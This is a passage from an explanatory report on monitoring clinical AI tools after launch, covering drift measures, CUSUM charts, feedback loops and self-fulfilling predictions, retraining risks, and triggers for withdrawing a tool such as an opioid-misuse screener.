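SPIRIT-AI, a companion to CONSORT-AI, covers trial protocols. TRIPOD-LLM adapts TRIPOD+AI, the checklist for prediction models, to large language models. A silent trial falls between the stages these checklists cover, so TRIPOD+AI applies to its accuracy results but not to practical matters such as how many notes failed to arrive.

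The checklists would have helped readers of several studies. For example, SMART-AI's developers left out details about which patients they excluded from the alert, and DECIDE-AI calls for that kind of detail. The later comparison of readmissions fits none of the three checklists well, because it measured the effect of a live tool without randomising anyone.

A completed checklist makes a study easier to judge, but the study may still be weak. Authors can report fully that they tested a model on only 14 patients with the condition, which is too few. The checklist is most useful to a committee when items are missing. If a vendor's validation report leaves out calibration or the handling of missing notes, the committee should ask for that information before it approves a silent trial.

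## What has to be watched after launch, and when should the tool be switched off?

A committee approves a tool using evidence from past patients, but after launch the patients and the notes keep changing, and the tool itself changes what staff do. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care monitors its tools at three levels: system integrity (whether the software runs), performance (whether its output is still accurate) and impact (whether it still benefits anyone). Each monitoring plan names the measures, the review dates, who must act and how.

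### What to measure, and how often

For an opioid screener like SMART-AI, a reasonable schedule would be:

| Measure | How often | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming notes, by type and location | Hourly | A feed has stopped, or somebody has renamed a field |
| Distribution of scores | Weekly | The patients or the notes have changed |
| Flagged patients per 1,000, and total alerts | Weekly | Staff have too much work, or the model is missing patients |
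| Orders, dismissals and reasons | Monthly | Clinicians distrust the alert, or the wrong people see it |
| Sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration | Quarterly | The model has become less accurate |
| The same figures for each patient group | Yearly, with data pooled | The model works badly for some patients |

The distribution of scores can give an earlier warning than the number of alerts. About 99% of Wisconsin's patients never triggered an alert, so their scores could double without changing the alert rate. Software that drafts notes could cause such a shift.

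Covid-19 showed why a hospital should track both the alert rate and the total number of alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). From three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid case to three weeks after, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so a higher rate may have been appropriate. But the total also rose, from 953 to 1,363 alerts a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

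Three to four weeks after its first Covid patient, the University of Michigan paused its alerts because nurses had complained. Across the 24 hospitals studied, the share of patients who triggered alerts had stayed at 9 to 10% in the eight weeks before the first case, and it reached 15% two weeks after. A weekly check with a limit of 12% would probably have detected the increase before the nurses complained.

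Accuracy takes longer to measure because someone has to establish which patients had the condition. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting failing models, notes that this information often arrives late or is impossible to get. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart uses each case as it comes in. Suppose a physician reviews every flagged patient, and the hospital wants at least 65% of flags to be correct. Each false flag adds 0.65 to a running total, and each correct flag subtracts 0.35, but never takes the total below zero. If 76% of flags are correct, as at Rush, the total keeps returning to zero. If only 40% are correct, it passes a limit of 5 after about 20 flags, which would take four to five weeks at Wisconsin.

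*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for formal tests of this kind because they give hospitals a reason to intervene that depends less on personal impressions.

### Why a working tool can look broken

After launch, effective treatment makes an accurate model look inaccurate, a problem that a silent trial avoids. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would be readmitted without follow-up care. The model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100, and follow-up care prevents half of the readmissions among flagged patients. The last column shows a different hospital, where follow-up care prevents no readmissions and the model has become less accurate.

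| | No follow-up | Follow-up works | Model gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions among 160 flagged patients | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Readmissions among 840 other patients | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 40% |

A committee that looked only at positive predictive value would see the same drop in both hospitals, and might switch off a programme that prevents 40 readmissions. The readmission rate among unflagged patients helps to distinguish the two cases, because it stays at 2.4% when follow-up works and rises to 7.1% when the model misses more people. This check can mislead if the hospital starts admitting sicker patients.

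The problem is smaller for SMART-AI, which detects an existing condition. A consultation doesn't erase the opioid misuse that prompted it, so the flag is still correct. But the addiction team examines flagged patients and may never see the others. If the hospital counts only diagnosed cases, the model's sensitivity will look too high. This is called verification bias, which *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes as one of the earliest known examples of a test distorting its own evaluation.

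### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

A tool can also look accurate because it harms patients. The main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) is a hospital that wants to spare people with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only the patients its model predicts will live another six months. People with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. Withholding radiotherapy can then shorten their lives, which makes the model's predictions look correct.

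In an example with invented numbers, 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 40 of the fast-growing group and 60 of the slow-growing group survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the fast-growing group survive. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the groups now differ more, even though 20 more patients have died.

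In one situation the paper analyzes, a tool directs extra treatment to high-risk patients whom nobody treated before. A falling AUC then means that these patients benefited, and a rising AUC means that they were harmed. The proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals meet those conditions, so most can't use the AUC to tell whether a tool helps. But the result does show that a stable AUC doesn't make a tool safe.

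Good calibration after launch doesn't show that the tool is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, using it has changed no treatment that affects the outcome. Suppose an alert halves the risk of patients with a predicted risk of 20%. Only 10% of them now have the event, so the model looks miscalibrated because the alert worked. If the team lowers their scores to 10% and the alert threshold is 15%, these patients will no longer trigger the alert that reduced their risk.

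A violence score could also cause the violence it predicts. If staff respond to a high score by restricting a patient, the patient may get angry and threaten someone, and the prediction will then look correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a slower process, in which doctors stop offering ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) to stem-cell transplant patients because a model predicts that fewer than 10% would survive. Survival in that group may then get worse, and nobody finds out whether better ECMO technology would have saved some of them.

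### When the model reads about its own alert

Models that read notes have an additional feedback loop, because clinicians write about alerts and the model then reads what they wrote. Suppose a doctor sees the alert for the man with the infected arm and writes, "Opioid use disorder alert fired. Disagree, takes tablets for back pain." SMART-AI recalculates the score after each new note in the first 24 hours. The network would probably receive a code for opioid use disorder but nothing for "disagree", so the doctor's objection could raise the score. The false alarm would also become part of the man's medical history if his next admission note listed "previous opioid alert".

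Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from CONCERN, the warning system based on nurses' charting. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 clinicians who used it, including eight nurses. The content of nursing notes was one of the system's five groups of inputs, and a dashboard showed which entries had contributed to a patient's score. One nurse said a red score could serve as evidence that a patient needed intervention. A nurse who wants a doctor to act could therefore be tempted to chart in a way that raises the score. That might help the patient, but the entries would no longer mean what they meant in the training data.

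A similar loop arises when software writes part of the record. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had a language model add a diagnosis to the records of 300 hospital admissions. The records did not support the diagnosis, which was worded as a possibility. Other models then summarised each stay. The main one repeated the diagnosis in 25% of cases when it was related to the patient's illness and in 16% when it was not. It almost always kept the wording tentative, but a tentative diagnosis can still lead to tests. A clinician judged that five of seven genuine errors that got through would probably prompt unnecessary investigation or change the patient's care.

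The study used artificial errors and measured summaries, not risk scores. It also tested only one step, from one model's addition to another model's summary, so it can't show whether such errors fade or build up as models keep reading and writing the record. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) warns that AI-written text stays in the record and that later models will learn from it.

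Hospitals can weaken the feedback loop by asking clinicians to respond in the alert window instead of in a note, and by removing sentences about the alert from notes before the model reads them. They can also score a sample of patients with and without those sentences to see how much the scores change.

### How can a hospital measure accuracy once staff act on the score?

#### Hiding some alerts

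The simplest approach is to hide the alert for a random share of flagged patients, which in effect continues the silent trial on a small scale. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) conclude in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* that evaluations without experimental data need strong assumptions, give only best-case estimates, or measure nothing meaningful.

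This approach works only for tools that flag many patients. NYUTron flagged about 13,080 discharges in four months. Hiding 5% of those flags would provide about 650 patients, enough to estimate its positive predictive value to within about three percentage points. SMART-AI flagged 157 stays in eight months, so hiding one in ten would provide only 16 patients, far too few for a useful estimate.

The ethical objection to hiding an alert is that it may deprive a patient of care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 9 to 29%). If 14% of patients would die without an alert, and alerts do cause a reduction of that size, they would prevent about 27 deaths per 1,000 patients.

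The usual defense of withholding alerts from some patients is that they still get ordinary care, and that without a comparison nobody knows whether the alert helps. This is convincing for Wisconsin's opioid alert, which barely changed the consultation rate, but much less so for CONCERN in the hospitals where a trial has already found fewer deaths. For tools whose benefit is uncertain, a hospital can reduce the possible harm by always showing the alert for the highest scores and by setting an end date for the comparison.

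Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, think clinicians would reject randomisation because similar patients might get different predictions. But a trial can hide some scores without changing them, and Vanderbilt and the CONCERN hospitals have randomised how or where clinicians saw the output.

#### Modelling the treatment

Statisticians can instead estimate what would have happened without treatment. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of them severely ill. Nurses phone 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others. Of the 50 patients who get no call, 14 return to hospital, including 6 of the 10 severely ill and 8 of the other 40. That is 28%, but severely ill patients are underrepresented in this group. To correct for this, statisticians weight each patient in the group by one divided by the chance of getting no call, so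 each severely ill patient has a weight of 5 and each of the others 1.25. The estimated readmission rate without calls is then 40%.

The method fails if nurses phone every severely ill patient, because no unphoned patients are left to represent that group. It also fails if nurses choose whom to phone for reasons missing from the data, such as how confused a patient sounded. The first problem gets worse as staff trust the model more. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, used simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated.

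The later study by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated a readmission model that suddenly lost accuracy. Monitoring that ignored treatment was sometimes the first to detect the drop and sometimes among the last. The most sensitive method accounted for treatment and looked for patient groups whose predicted risks were too extreme. Randomising follow-up care sped up detection only when the change affected the care option that clinicians chose less often, but a randomised group is still the best way to find out whether the alert helps.

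#### Reviewing charts

For SMART-AI, chart review is the most practical method. One physician could read the charts of all flagged stays, about 20 a month, preferably without seeing the scores. Missed cases are harder to find. At the rates measured at Rush, 300 random charts of unflagged patients would contain about one case of opioid misuse. Reviewers would find more by reading the charts of patients who scored just below the threshold, or whom the addiction team saw without an alert. They can learn from these samples why the model misses people, but can't use them to get an unbiased estimate of its sensitivity.

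### Retraining and other updates

Retraining a model on recent records can make it worse, because its earlier predictions have influenced those records. Adam and colleagues simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care patients. They assumed that doctors who trusted a wrong prediction of death would give only palliative care, so that the patient died and the record seemed to confirm the prediction. With each round of retraining on such records, the model wrongly predicted death for more patients, while its AUC stayed about the same. Retraining on only the newest data worsened the model most, and keeping the original training data slowed the decline. The assumption about palliative care is extreme, and the effect was much smaller when the simulated doctors were sceptical.

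Successful treatment causes the opposite problem. Flagged patients avoid the event, so their risk factors look less dangerous in the new records. According to Newswise, Vaid and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on such records perform worse. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. But those outcomes mostly belong to high-risk patients, whose records are the most useful for training. Records of patients whose alerts the hospital hid at random are better training data.

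The amount of testing should depend on what has changed:

| Change | Minimum test before use |
|---|---|
| New threshold | Recount flags from stored scores and check the workload |
| Recalibration | Compare predictions with outcomes in later patients, allowing for treatment |
| New note template or record-system update | Send test notes through the system and check the scores daily for two weeks |
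| Retraining on newer notes | Temporal test, comparison of patient groups and silent trial |
| New language model or prompt | The same tests as for a retrained model |

A supplier can replace the language model inside a product without changing anything on the clinician's screen. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the share of related but unsupported diagnoses that reached the summary ranged from about 6% to 31%, depending on which model read the record. Standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of any such change and to keep the old version running until the hospital has tested the new one.

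A hospital can limit the chart review needed to compare two versions by running both on the same stored notes and reviewing only the patients on whom they disagree. Suppose that among 2,000 stays the old version flags 18 and the new one flags 24, with 14 in common. Four patients are then flagged only by the old version and ten only by the new one, so a physician reads 14 charts. If three of those four patients and four of those ten misused opioids, the update finds one more case and raises five more false alarms.

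### How many hospitals monitor their models?

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they monitor at least some of them. In the 2023 American Hospital Association survey, 65% of hospitals used such models, and 61% of those had checked accuracy on their own patients, according to a study reported by MedTech Dive. In the 2024 survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive models said they evaluated or monitored them after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, gives 58.1% as the share that monitored at all, which seems to be a misreading of the 58% figure.

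Even the lower figure may be too high. Only about half of the hospitals invited in 2024 responded, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a yearly meeting to a daily check. The surveys also don't single out models that read notes. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept questions about AI in this year's survey. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), most health systems lack the staff or money to monitor models comprehensively. A hospital with too little of either should run fewer models.

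### When to switch it off

Hospitals do withdraw tools, but they seldom publish the exact limits that led them to. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports that the University of Wisconsin's health system, where SMART-AI runs, has replaced some AI tools with better versions and retired others. UC Davis Health in California approved 14 models and withdrew one because of questions about its fairness. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* reports that Mahaska Health in Iowa dropped pilots that had not proved their value in clinical work or that Epic was likely to duplicate.

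*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, a framework for ethics boards, recommends setting the triggers for suspending a tool in advance. For an opioid screener, these cases suggest the following:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Notes have been missing from the scores for four hours | Hide the alert until engineers have fixed the feed and rescored patients |
| The number of flagged patients doubles over four weeks, or staff can't keep up | Hide the alert and investigate |
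| The CUSUM chart passes its limit | Pause the alert until a chart review finds the cause |
| Sensitivity is clearly lower in one patient group, and an update doesn't fix it | Withdraw the tool |
| After a year, flagged patients are no more likely to get treatment than similar patients without an alert | Retire the tool |
| Another tool does the job better in a silent comparison | Replace it |
| The tool has no clinical owner, or its date for retesting has passed | Switch it off automatically |

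The limits have to suit the number of alerts. Wisconsin had four or five newly flagged patients a week, so the weekly count would double by chance about twice a year, while a four-week count would almost never do so. The automatic expiry is a version of the "sunset" clause in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021), which suggests short licences for systems that change and that a hospital cannot monitor.

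When a hospital hides an alert, it should tell clinicians the same day, because they may otherwise assume that a patient without an alert is at low risk. If the input data are still reliable, the model can keep scoring patients without showing the results, so that the team can check whether flagged patients receive less treatment, or do worse, without the alert.
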